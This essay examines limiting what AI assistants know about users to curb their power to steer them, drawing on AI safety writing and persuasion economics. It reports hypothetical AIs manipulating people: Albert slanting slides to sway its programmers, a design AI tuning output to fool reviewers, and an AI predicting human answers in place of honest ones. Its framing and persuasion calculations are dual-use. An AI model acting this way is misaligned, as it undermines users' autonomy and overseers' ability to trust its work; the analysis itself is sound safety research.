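# Limiting what an AI assistant knows about its user to reduce its power to steer them

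## What an assistant's model of its user is, and why some would limit it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. The more it knows about a user, the better it can tailor its advice to her and predict how she will react to different ways of phrasing it. Some researchers would limit how well it can predict users' reactions, so that it has less power to steer them.

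An accountant has an offer from a smaller firm in another city. It pays a fifth more than her present job, but the firm is four years old and could fail, and the move would put her three hours from her parents. She asks an assistant whether to take it. The assistant has a year of notes on her: she once stayed too long in a job and regretted it, and her father was ill last winter. It could give her any of several accurate answers. One opens with what she would lose by staying and mentions her parents near the end. A second opens with her parents. A third lays everything out in a table and recommends nothing. If the assistant can foresee that she will accept after reading the first, decline after reading the second, and, after reading the third, put off deciding until the offer lapses, which should it give her?

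People do ask assistants such questions. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of those, people asked what they themselves should do, and 26% of these requests concerned work and careers.

An assistant with perfect foresight cannot stay out of the accountant's decision. It might choose the table because a table looks neutral, but it would know that she would lose the offer as a result. It might pick an answer at random, but that is still a decision to leave her career to chance, and it would know the result as soon as it picked. Refusing to answer has foreseeable effects too. Douglas Reay's *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fictional AI called Albert in this position. Albert prepares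 the most neutral slides it can for its programmers, predicts that they will respond with what it considers a mistake, and then works out a slanted version that would change their minds. Once Albert has made the first prediction, showing the neutral slides also means accepting an outcome it has foreseen.

People who arrange choices for others face this problem too. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She can order the dishes randomly, or order them to make customers best off, to make them as fat as possible, or to give them what they would have chosen on their own. The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because over a fair range of choices people have no settled preference until they see the arrangement. Sunstein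 and Thaler conclude that she should arrange the food for the customers' good and leave them free to choose something else.

Another way to reduce an assistant's power to steer its user is to limit what it knows about them. The assistant would then be like a cafeteria director who has never noticed that the order of the dishes affects what people choose. She still has to put something first, but she can't choose it for its effect. The idea predates today's assistants. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds in detail, and Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), warned that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". The limits for an assistant already on the market are milder, such as keeping no notes between conversations, filtering the notes that reach it, or discouraging it from guessing what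 its user is like.

### The terms

An assistant's user model is whatever it stores, receives or infers about one person that lets it predict that person's reactions. The accountant's regret about her old job is part of it. Because the definition is based on prediction, it also includes some facts that nobody would think of as sensitive. For example, if she likes short answers, the assistant can expect her not to read a consideration it puts at the end.

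General knowledge of people is what a system knows about how people tend to react, as opposed to what it knows about one identified user. In an example from Sunstein and Thaler, patients who hear that 90 percent of those who have a procedure are alive after five years agree to it far more often than patients who hear that 10 percent are dead. Anyone who knows this can use it to influence a patient they know nothing about.

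Those two sentences about survival are framings, which present the same matter with different wording, order or emphasis. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes framing as one way to alter the setting in which people choose, and notes that a model does this whenever it presents some options more attractively than others. Selecting content can have the same effect. In Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't get through them all, so the valet can change the will by choosing which photographs of one grandnephew go on top, even though every photograph is genuine.

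Influence here means any effect an assistant has on a user's beliefs or choices, whether or not it is intended. The definition is broad because it is hard to say which influence is bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, Bob never wants to be shown conspiracy theories. Afterwards he wants to see nothing else, so his later satisfaction does not settle whether the system treated him well. The paper also examines eight objectives that a designer might give an AI whose users' preferences change. Each either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing. An assistant with no influence is therefore not a realistic goal.

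Steering power is narrower, and means how far an assistant could move a user toward a chosen outcome by selecting what it says and how. Real foresight is never as exact as in the accountant's case, so suppose instead that she would accept the job with a probability of 70% after the answer about the cost of staying, 50% after the table and 30% after the answer about her parents. An assistant that knows these figures and aims to get her to accept can raise the probability by 20 percentage points, from 50% with the table to 70% with the answer about the cost of staying. An assistant that does not know them could give the same three answers, but it cannot choose among them for their effect on her unless it can work out which answer would be most effective from general knowledge of people.

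An assistant may have steering power in this sense and never use it. Whether it uses that power depends largely on what its developers have asked it to do. Arbital's *User maximization* gives the rule of thumb that if designers tell an AI to maximize a quantity that includes the user's response, they have told it to optimize the user.

Personalization is changing an assistant's answers according to information about the individual user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way and counts information that the system infers as well as information it already has. An assistant told to answer everyone alike may still have a model of each user, so limiting either personalization or the user model does not automatically limit the other.

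### How an assistant comes to know its user

Today's assistants run on language models, programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Whatever the model has learned about how people worry, bargain and change their minds is in those numbers. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes this as fixed knowledge suited to broad, common-sense tasks, and memory as a complement from outside the weights. The weights don't contain information about the accountant because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, the model is not trained on the particular user and adapts to her only when it produces an answer. Public figures are an exception, since the training text may include a good deal about them. Switching off an assistant's memory therefore leaves all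 of its general knowledge of people in place.

Facts specific to the accountant reach the model as text. Before each answer, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, her question and whatever information the product holds about her into one input. Some of that information is memory, which the product keeps from earlier conversations and supplies to the assistant in later ones. It may also include a profile, a summary of her traits, views or circumstances. She need not have written the profile herself. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the profile from a user's conversations and keeps revising it. Akbulut and colleagues mention several sources of user information in current products: memory across sessions, fields that users fill in (ChatGPT's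 "custom instructions", Gemini's "personal context") and data from other companies' apps.

*MAPLE* (2026) describes a design for assistants that learn about their users. The system searches its memory for preferences relevant to the question and loads them into the input as a short note, for instance that this user prefers code to prose and wants implementation-level detail. The model then follows a standing instruction to adapt its style accordingly. How much it adapts depends on that instruction, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives sample versions of differing strength. The one labelled ordinary supplies twenty memories and allows the model to adjust its framing even where the core answer is the same for everybody. A more aggressive one directs the model to tailor "examples, emphasis, and framing" to the user's profile, including on factual questions. If the accountant's old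 regret were among the memories, either instruction would permit an answer that opens with the drawbacks of staying, even if nobody intended to move her toward the job.

The conversation itself is the remaining source, and the hardest to block. The accountant may mention her father in the question, and how she writes also reveals things about her. According to *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), language models infer attributes of their users without being asked and change their behaviour to match, which amounts to an implicit user model.

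Researchers dispute how good the evidence for such an inner model is. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that simple classifiers could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of a Llama-2 chat model, and they took this as a sign that the model builds a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) objects that the wording of the conversations predicts all four attributes almost as well with no language model involved. The published accuracies therefore cannot settle whether the model has a user model. If this is right, limiting what an assistant infers is still hard, because the clues are in the user's own sentences, which the assistant has to read in order to answer. However, the users in that data were role-played, and real people may write less stereotypically.

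### The case for limits and what it depends on

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes a moderate case for restraint, arguing that an assistant is not better just because it can predict what a user will go along with. It would let assistants use low-stakes preferences such as tone, format and length fairly freely, but put stronger controls on signs of vulnerability, guesses about emotional state and predictions of what someone will do when the stakes are high. The accountant's regret and her father's illness would fall under the stronger controls.

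*Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes how even a preference as innocent as "keep it brief" can lead an assistant to decide what its user needs to know. The assistant saves the preference once and then applies it to later questions about health, money or law that the user did not have in mind when she stated it. She cannot notice what was left out, because she sees only the shorter answer.

Others think the problem is what an assistant is trying to do, rather than how much it knows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in reply to Armstrong's post about the valet. If an AI is trying to change its user's mind without her realizing it, that is wrong however pleasant the conversation, and the remedy is to correct the AI's aim. On this view, a well-meaning assistant can know the accountant as well as an old friend does. Another participant in the discussion was less sure. An honest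 AI might arrange its arguments to be easy to follow, make them very convincing as a side effect, and lead its user to a wrong conclusion that no amount of questioning would expose. Good intentions would not prevent this, and it is not clear that limiting what the AI knows about her would either.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further. It acknowledges the concern that detailed profiles give a system the means to manipulate people, but argues that a system built around majority preferences also manipulates them, by pushing everyone to conform. The paper is about training models, but its argument also applies to limits on memory and profiles. An assistant that knows nothing about the accountant will answer her as it would answer a typical person with a job offer, and that answer will also push her one way or another.

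Whether limits are worth having therefore depends on three questions, all of which experiments can at least partly address.

1. Do the limits really reduce what the assistant can predict about its user? Deleting the note about the accountant's father achieves little if she brings him up herself, or if the assistant can guess most of what matters from a few paragraphs of her prose.

2. Does an assistant that predicts less also influence less? The natural comparison is between an informed assistant and a blind assistant, meaning the same assistant with and without a user model of the person it is talking to. The blind one keeps its general knowledge of people, and it still has to open with something. It may change just as many decisions, only without anyone having foreseen which ones.

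3. How much help do users lose? A friend who knew about the father's illness would probably raise it, and the accountant might be glad of the reminder. A blind assistant can do so only if she thinks to mention it first.

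## Early proposals for AI systems that do not model people

The first people to propose such limits were thinking of future AI systems far more capable than today's assistants. They wanted those systems to know little about human minds in general, which is a much broader limit than withholding notes about one user. Critics answered that this would make the systems less useful without making them much safer. Both objections also apply, less strongly, to limits on what an assistant knows about its user.

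### The behaviorist genie

Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety, calls one such system a behaviorist genie. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and machines in any depth, but its designers would let it represent minds only through a set of approved, simple models. It could still be very powerful. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example of an AI that invents and deploys nanotechnology.

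The restriction was meant to avoid several dangers. An AI that can predict its programmers in detail can deceive or manipulate them. A sufficiently exact simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so the AI could harm someone merely by thinking about people. An AI that understands minds, including its own, may also find it easier to improve itself. Arbital also lists the danger that an AI might model distant, hostile superintelligences, which could then influence it. Of these dangers, only manipulation is very relevant to a chatbot that gives career advice.

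Arbital sketches two designs, one of which has the AI detect when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and pass that part to the approved models. For example, a request to design a bridge becomes partly a problem about minds once the AI considers how drivers will react to fog. The detector would have to catch every such case, including those where the AI models something that people have only partly affected, which includes a great deal on an inhabited planet. The programmers might make an exception for themselves and allow a richer model of some of their intentions, as long as it was too crude to use for manipulating them. If the AI could rewrite its own code, all of this would have to keep working after the changes.

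The other design is an AI that cannot improve itself and whose algorithms its builders know. They would make it bad at modelling people from the start. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI began thinking about it, and would never approve manipulating programmers. Arbital points out that this takes constant vigilance, especially if the AI proposes a new subject every second.

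In a comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano thought the idea of AI that does not model people could wait until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. They might do so only if every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. He also doubted that the sacrifice would achieve much, because if designers can control an AI only as long as it never thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause harm in some other way.

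The first objection is stronger the more ignorance the designers want. An AI that understands no psychology is useless for a great many tasks, but an assistant that keeps no notes between conversations can still do most of what people ask of it. The second objection is harder to avoid by requiring less ignorance, because an assistant that would manipulate the accountant if it had a file on her has the same aim without the file.

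The idea later reappeared in a looser form in a list of principles for a limited AI that people could safely correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, explained in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing the list for a work of fiction. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list, which includes a rule called Behaviorism, under which the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". Another rule requires the AI to keep fields of knowledge separate, so that it does not use its model of its operators while working out how to build a molecular tool. This second rule limits when the AI uses its knowledge of people, but does not remove that knowledge. A filter on an assistant's memory works similarly when it withholds the note about the accountant's father from a question about spreadsheets.

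### Why ignorance might make a system easier to check

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a more general argument in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns from what people say, do or approve of. They argue that a human model captures what looks good to people with limited time and information, which causes problems when that differs from what they would want on reflection.

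In the main example, engineers have built a highly capable AI and want it to design the transit system of a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They test it on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented data. Each time, it produces a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and measurements to support it. The engineers must then decide whether to let it plan the real city.

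Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far reviewers can trust an AI's design for a city depends on whether the AI has a model of people. If it knows about trains and streets but nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what they approve of, its design may be suited partly to the city and partly to them. The reviewers cannot easily tell which parts suit the city and which suit them, because their own judgement is their only test. The AI may also have learned that they presumably prefer not to be fooled, but then their safety depends on its having learned that preference correctly.

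To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an AI produces 100 transit system designs, of which 50 are good, and reviewers approve 45 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good (45 out of 55). If the AI learns what reviewers look for and gets 40 bad designs approved instead of 10, that chance falls to 53% (45 out of 85), even though the AI is no worse at designing transit systems and the reviewers are as careful as before.

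Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when a system models people, its output has more mutual information with human judgement, meaning that each reveals more about the other. Human judgement is then a less independent check on the output. They compare this to an exam. If a student prepares by practising on old papers instead of studying the subject, her grade mainly shows how well she takes that exam, not what she knows.

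Kumar and Garrabrant admit that keeping a system ignorant of people does not remove the problem. If reviewers find a flaw, the engineers will repair the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws the reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a system that considers the reviewers every time it searches for a design. Still, the same process could affect an assistant that knows nothing about its individual users, if its developers keep whichever version users rate most highly.

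### The claim that modelling is close to manipulation

Their second argument is that engineers rarely build exactly what they meant to build, so they should want every system that differs slightly from the intended one to be safe too. An error is likely to change how a system uses its knowledge. If the system has a good psychological model of people, that knowledge includes which mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to what it does. The system already has most of what it needs to manipulate them, so a small error could be enough to make it do so. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore call human modelling and human manipulation close "in design space".

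They apply the same reasoning to other errors. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, the result is much worse when the goal was to satisfy human preferences than when it was to solve puzzles. If an AI cares about what people value, outsiders can also threaten those things to influence it.

One commenter on the post said the closeness claim sounded like magical thinking and offered a counterexample. A data scientist at a police department notices that detectives waste time on crimes that never get solved, and wants to train a simple statistical model to predict which cases are solvable. The commenter asked whether anyone should stop this project because the program is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

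The example does show that knowledge about people isn't dangerous by itself. The police program outputs a probability and can't act on it. An assistant talking to the accountant has to choose an answer, and a fairly small change in how it chooses would let it use its estimates of her reactions to steer her. The commenter's broader point is harder to answer. Any system that operates in the real world will probably learn about people and their preferences anyway, so its designers will have to solve the resulting problems.

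Garrabrant later gave a different account of how modelling people is close to manipulating them. In February 2021 he discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind (transcript in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). He now worried less that a system would slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more that observers could not tell which it was doing. He thought that with twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. If he is right, a ban on all modelling of people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

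The police example does not count against this version, because Garrabrant no longer claims that a harmless program will turn into a harmful one. This version also describes a real difficulty with assistants. An assistant might open its answer to the accountant with the drawbacks of staying in her job because that is the clearest place to begin, or because it predicts that this opening will get her to leave, and the text could be the same in both cases. Shah agreed that oversight is harder when a system's task is close to manipulation, but was much more optimistic that people could oversee such systems.

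### What useful systems have to know

Kumar and Garrabrant describe several difficulties with their own proposal. It is unclear what people would do with a system that knew nothing about them. Even if it were superb at proving theorems or arranging atoms, somebody would still have to turn that ability into a better future. Many tasks also require or reveal information about people. The designer of a transit system needs to know something about passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains hints about whoever composed it. People are bad at stating exactly what they want, which is one reason to build systems that can work out what they meant. For some tasks, the best available method may be to copy part of how humans think.

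They conclude that designers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide early which to do. MIRI thought this important enough to quote at length in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

Shah saw the choice as a matter of degree. In the conversation that Bensinger published, he placed systems on a scale from 0 to 10 according to how much they model people, and argued that their position depends mainly on the task. A marketing system, for example, needs to know far more about people than a physics system does. But no useful system sits at zero, because an AI needs some information about human preferences to do anything its users like. Shah favoured directing AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. A general assistant is a difficult case by that standard, because people use it for personal problems as well as technical ones.

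The conversation also brought out a conflict between keeping a system ignorant of people and supervising it. If people grade only a physics system's results, it can learn physics without learning much about the graders. If they also grade its reasoning, which many safety researchers want to do, it learns what the graders regard as good reasoning. Garrabrant raised this point, and Shah, who had begun with a stronger claim, accepted it. Shah guessed that grading the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he said was made up, and add about 1% to that in a marketing system. In a summary written afterwards, he treated the conflict as the main argument against avoiding human models. Designers who avoid them give up a form of oversight that could make the system considerably safer.

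Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems became more capable. An ignorant physics system that is only somewhat smarter than people probably couldn't trick them, because tricking people takes knowledge of them. A far more capable one that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, and could learn about people quickly. He thought the approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant argued that the two approaches carry different risks and that researchers had neglected one of them. He was not satisfied with either, and did not claim that ignorance was safer.

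Christiano considered a related proposal in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, posted in June 2021. When developers train an AI to answer questions, they may reward answers that people judge correct. They want the AI to answer honestly, but it may instead learn to predict what a human would say, which earns the same reward as long as the humans are right. If the developers kept the AI from learning what people are like, predicting their answers would be harder, and answering honestly might be the easier of the two to learn.

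Christiano saw that hiding information about humans from the AI would block one route to the bad outcome, in which the AI reuses its existing model of humans. But he expected the information to leak. The AI could infer how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them from objects they have made, and how they see the world from the training questions. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting smarter. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, though he might return to hiding information if everything else failed.

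### A model of one person as a breach of privacy

Adele Lopez, in a short post that describes itself as basically the behaviorist genie again, began with the experience of the person being modeled, rather than with people in general as Kumar and Garrabrant had. A simple request is not manipulative, but Lopez thinks that someone who uses a complete model of your mind to phrase things so that you do exactly what they want has crossed an important line. The wrong lies in using a model so detailed that whoever has it can control what you do. Lopez believes that this is a large part of what people are protecting when they talk about privacy.

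People usually control how much others know about them by limiting contact. Lopez doubted that this would work against a very capable AI, which might learn a lot from exchanges that seem harmless, or work out what everyone is like by studying a few people closely. The proposed remedy was to identify the AI's models of people and limit their strength. By default, the AI might have only a fixed model of the physical conditions that keep a person healthy. It could use a detailed model for a particular purpose, such as finding the cause of someone's depression, but would have to return to the simple one for everything else, including its own planning.

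Commenters disagreed about whether people need this much privacy. One observed that neighbours in rural villages know far more about one another than city people do, and suggested that modern levels of privacy may not make anyone happier. Another replied that many people who moved from such villages to cities say they left for exactly this reason. Others defined manipulation as pushing people without their knowledge or against their will, so they considered it acceptable to coach someone or cure an addiction at the person's request, however much the helper knows.

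Shah's objection applies to Lopez's default model, because an AI that knows only how to keep the accountant fed and warm does not know what she wants from a job. The exceptions are more promising, because they let an assistant know something for one purpose without having it available for all the others. But someone has to decide which purpose a question serves, and a question can serve more than one. The accountant's question about the job, for example, is partly about her father.

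### From ignorance of people to ignorance of one person

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models instead trained them on human text, and removing what those models have learned about people would be very hard.

One way to try to build such a system is to filter information about people out of its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied filtering to a narrower subject, training language models on text without documents related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter, which used a blocklist, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Knowledge of how people react is spread across far more subjects. A filter might catch psychology textbooks, but novels, court records, restaurant reviews and forum arguments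 also teach it, and a model trained without all of these would be of little use as an assistant.

The other way is to alter the model after training. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights most important to theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes and wants. In one test story, Sam finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what Sam thinks is inside. They excluded weights that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, then replaced the remainder of that group with average values. Changing as little as 0.001% of the model's weights substantially lowered its scores on the tests.

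The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but they became worse at repeating long passages accurately, and most scored lower on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The sensitive weights were tied to how these models track word order, so Wu and colleagues may have damaged the models' reading in general rather than removed anything specific to minds. In models that handle word order differently, they found no set of weights whose alteration had the same effect. Failing a story about popcorn also doesn't show that a model no longer knows that people dislike losses.

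Keeping a model from knowing about one particular user is easier than keeping it from thinking about people at all. A developer can leave the note about the accountant's father out of the model's input, without needing a detector for such thoughts. This also limits the system far less than Christiano feared for the genie, although experiments have measured some loss of helpfulness.

A limit on what an assistant knows about its user is also easier to test than a limit on what it knows about people in general. Garrabrant mentioned a technique for making credit scores fair, in which a second program predicts applicants' race from the scoring system's internal state, and developers train the scoring system until the predictions fail. A comment under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* explains why this is hard to do for general knowledge of people. The second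 program must not already have the fact it is meant to extract, but what humans are like is the same in every trial, so the program could learn it independently. Facts about individuals differ from one user to the next, so a developer could check whether a second program can recover a user's withheld details from the assistant's internal state. Any success would mean that those details were reaching the assistant.

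The arguments for ignorance are weaker when an AI system lacks knowledge of one person rather than of people in general. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted a system that did not know what looks good to its reviewers. An assistant without notes on its user still knows what looks good to most readers, so the user's approval of its advice is not the independent check Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. Withholding the notes only gives the user some protection against advice tailored to their particular weaknesses.

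How much a person gains from keeping their data private depends on how much people differ. In the comments on *Is AI Safety Dropping the Ball on Privacy?*, a LessWrong post in favour of keeping more personal data private, its author saw no realistic way to stop AI models of humans in general from improving. A commenter who had worked for several years in ad targeting said that most people fall into groups, and that it isn't hard to match a person to a group and use whatever works on that group. Privacy would then protect a person only if everyone sufficiently similar guarded theirs too. Another commenter expected the first few facts about a person to improve a prediction much more than later ones. If so, a limit that lets even a few facts through may achieve little. For example, if most people with an ailing parent turn down a distant job after reading an answer that opens with family, an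 assistant that learns only that a user considering such a job has an ailing father can make a good guess at what she will do.

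## How predicting a person's reactions becomes power to steer them

An accurate guess about a user helps an assistant steer them only if it changes the assistant's answer. If the same answer works best on everyone, the assistant can find it from general knowledge of people, so knowing the user adds nothing. A small calculation shows how much a user model can add, and economists' models of persuasion show how much a persuader loses by not knowing what the other person wants.

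### What a user model adds

Suppose an assistant aims to get users to make a particular choice, the target choice. Write p(f, u) for the probability that user u makes it after framing f. An informed assistant knows these probabilities for the user it is talking to, and picks the framing with the highest one. A blind assistant knows only how each framing does on average, and picks the framing with the best average. Their success rates are:

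Informed: the average over users of [the highest p(f, u) over framings]

Blind: the highest over framings of [the average p(f, u) over users]

The formulas differ only in whether averaging or choosing comes first. The informed rate can't be lower than the blind rate, because an informed assistant could always give everyone the blind assistant's framing. The user model adds the difference between the two rates, which is also the most that a limit on the user model can remove.

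For example, suppose a large group of people have job offers like the accountant's, and the target choice is to accept. Without any message, 50% accept. Half of the group mostly fear getting stuck in their present job (type X), and the other half mostly worry about moving away from their families (type Y). The assistant can use three framings, whose success rates here are invented.

| Framing | Type X accept | Type Y accept | Average |
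|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens with the cost of staying | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B: opens with ways to stay close to family after a move | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| C: opens with the pay rise | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With no message, 50% of users accept. A blind assistant, which doesn't know whether a user is type X or type Y, sends everyone message C, and 60% accept. An informed assistant sends message A to type X and message B to type Y, and 70% accept. Blinding the assistant therefore halves its steering power, from a gain of 20 percentage points to 10.

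Now suppose C won over 68% of both types. The informed assistant would still use A and B and gain 20 points, but the blind one would gain 18 with C. The limit would remove only 2 of the 20 points, even though it hides as much about each user as before. As an assistant gets better at finding framings that work on everyone, it gains steering power, and limiting its user model becomes less useful.

Limiting what an assistant knows about its user therefore reduces its steering power only where people differ in which framing works best on them. It isn't enough that some people are easier to persuade than others. Suppose C won over 90% of type X and 30% of type Y, and was the best framing for both. A user model would let the assistant predict very different reactions from the two types, but it would add no steering power, because the assistant would choose C for everyone. How much real people differ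 in which framing works best on them is an empirical question.

The limit reduces an assistant's influence by the same amount whoever chose the target, so it weakens help as much as manipulation. If these people had already decided to take the job and had asked for help going through with it, the 10 points lost with a blind assistant would represent people who wanted to accept and didn't.

### When a guess about the user is good enough

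A real assistant has to guess a user's type. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability q. It wins over 70% of the users whose type it guesses right and 40% of the rest, so its success rate is 0.70q + 0.40(1 − q), or 0.40 + 0.30q. This beats the 60% from framing C only when q is greater than two thirds. If C won over 68%, the assistant would have to guess right more than 93% of the time to beat it.

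A poor user model can thus be worse than none for whoever wants users to make the target choice. An assistant that acts on guesses with 60% accuracy gets the target choice from 58% of users, two points fewer than if it had ignored the guesses and used C. An assistant with an accurate estimate of its error rate would avoid this by using C until its accuracy passed two thirds. Its user model would then add nothing below that threshold, 4 points at 80% accuracy and 7 points at 90%.

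A limit can therefore be useful without hiding everything. If it lowers the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 65%, it removes all 7 points. But a single fact may undo much of this. Suppose 80% of people with an ailing parent are type Y and 80% of people without one are type X. An assistant that learns only whether a user has an ailing parent guesses right 80% of the time, which recovers 4 of the 10 points that full knowledge would add.

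A low average accuracy can also hide the assistant's power to steer some users. Suppose one user in five mentions something that reveals her type for certain, and the assistant can only guess at the types of the others. It guesses right 60% of the time overall, which is below the threshold. But it can tailor its answer to the users it is sure of and give everyone else C, which wins over 62%. All of the extra steering power is then over the people who revealed the most. To check whether a limit works, a developer should look at the users about whom the assistant is most certain.

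### Persuading someone who reasons correctly

The users in this example simply react to framings. Economists have studied a listener who is harder to influence, because she knows what the persuader wants and correctly updates her beliefs on everything she hears, using the rules of probability. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the standard model, and "Bayesian" refers to this way of updating.

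In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 if an investigation reveals the truth every time.

The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation, even though the law requires him to report its full outcome. He designs one that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, for example through his choice of forensic tests and witnesses. A flagged defendant then has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdict is right in 70 of the 100 cases,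 as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

This plan works only if the prosecutor knows what the judge requires. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 60% likely, all 60 flagged defendants would go free. A prosecutor who was unsure of her standard might flag only 10 innocent people, so that each flagged defendant had a 75% chance of being guilty. Any judge whose standard was 75% or lower would then convict all 40 flagged defendants and be right in 90 cases out of 100. Not knowing the judge's standard would leave him with 20 fewer convictions and give her much better information.

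The job example does not capture this argument for limits. A persuader who doesn't know exactly how much evidence a person needs has to provide more than the minimum, and the extra evidence is real information. However, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that the prosecutor cannot conceal the result. A user usually can't see how an assistant chose what to mention.

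What the persuader wants also matters. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who decides whether to fund a study for a politician. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed policy that suits his employer. He does best by funding a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and by funding no study if it has less. He knows the politician's preferences perfectly in both cases, so his choice differs only because his aim does. This supports Christiano's view that the remedy for manipulation is to correct what an AI is trying to do, although it is only one example.

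### How much ignorance costs the persuader

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works if the persuader does not know the listener's preferences but can assign probabilities to them. The persuader then averages over the possible listeners, much as a blind assistant does. A harder test is to remove even those probabilities and consider the worst case.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a persuader loses by not knowing the preferences of a listener who either accepts or rejects an offer. His loss is the probability of acceptance he could have achieved had he known her preferences, minus the probability he actually achieves. He chooses his plan first, and an imagined adversary then picks the listener for whom the loss is greatest.

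A persuader who knows nothing about what the listener wants has no good plan. When the offer has only two possible conditions, such as good or bad, the worst-case loss is 50 percentage points. With n possible conditions, the worst-case loss is at least 1 − 2/√n, which is 80 points for 100 conditions and 98 points for 10,000.

Suppose most conditions are ordinary, and each makes the listener slightly unwilling to accept. She would love one of the remaining conditions and find the others intolerable. A persuader who knew which one she would love could make the same recommendation under that condition and all the ordinary ones, and she would nearly always accept. If he didn't know, his recommendation would probably cover an intolerable condition or leave out the one she would love.

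If the persuader instead knows how the listener ranks the conditions, even without knowing how much she likes each one, his worst-case loss is at most 1/e, or about 37 points, however many conditions there are. The loss is lower if the best condition is likely. For example, it is about 18 points if that condition has a probability of 80%. The persuader achieves this by recommending the offer whenever its condition ranks above a cut-off that he draws at random. A higher cut-off makes the recommendation more convincing but rarer.

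Coarse knowledge can be enough to steer someone, because a persuader can often know how a person ranks a set of options without a user model. Almost everyone would rather join a firm that is unlikely to fail, so an assistant knows this about the accountant before it knows anything else about her.

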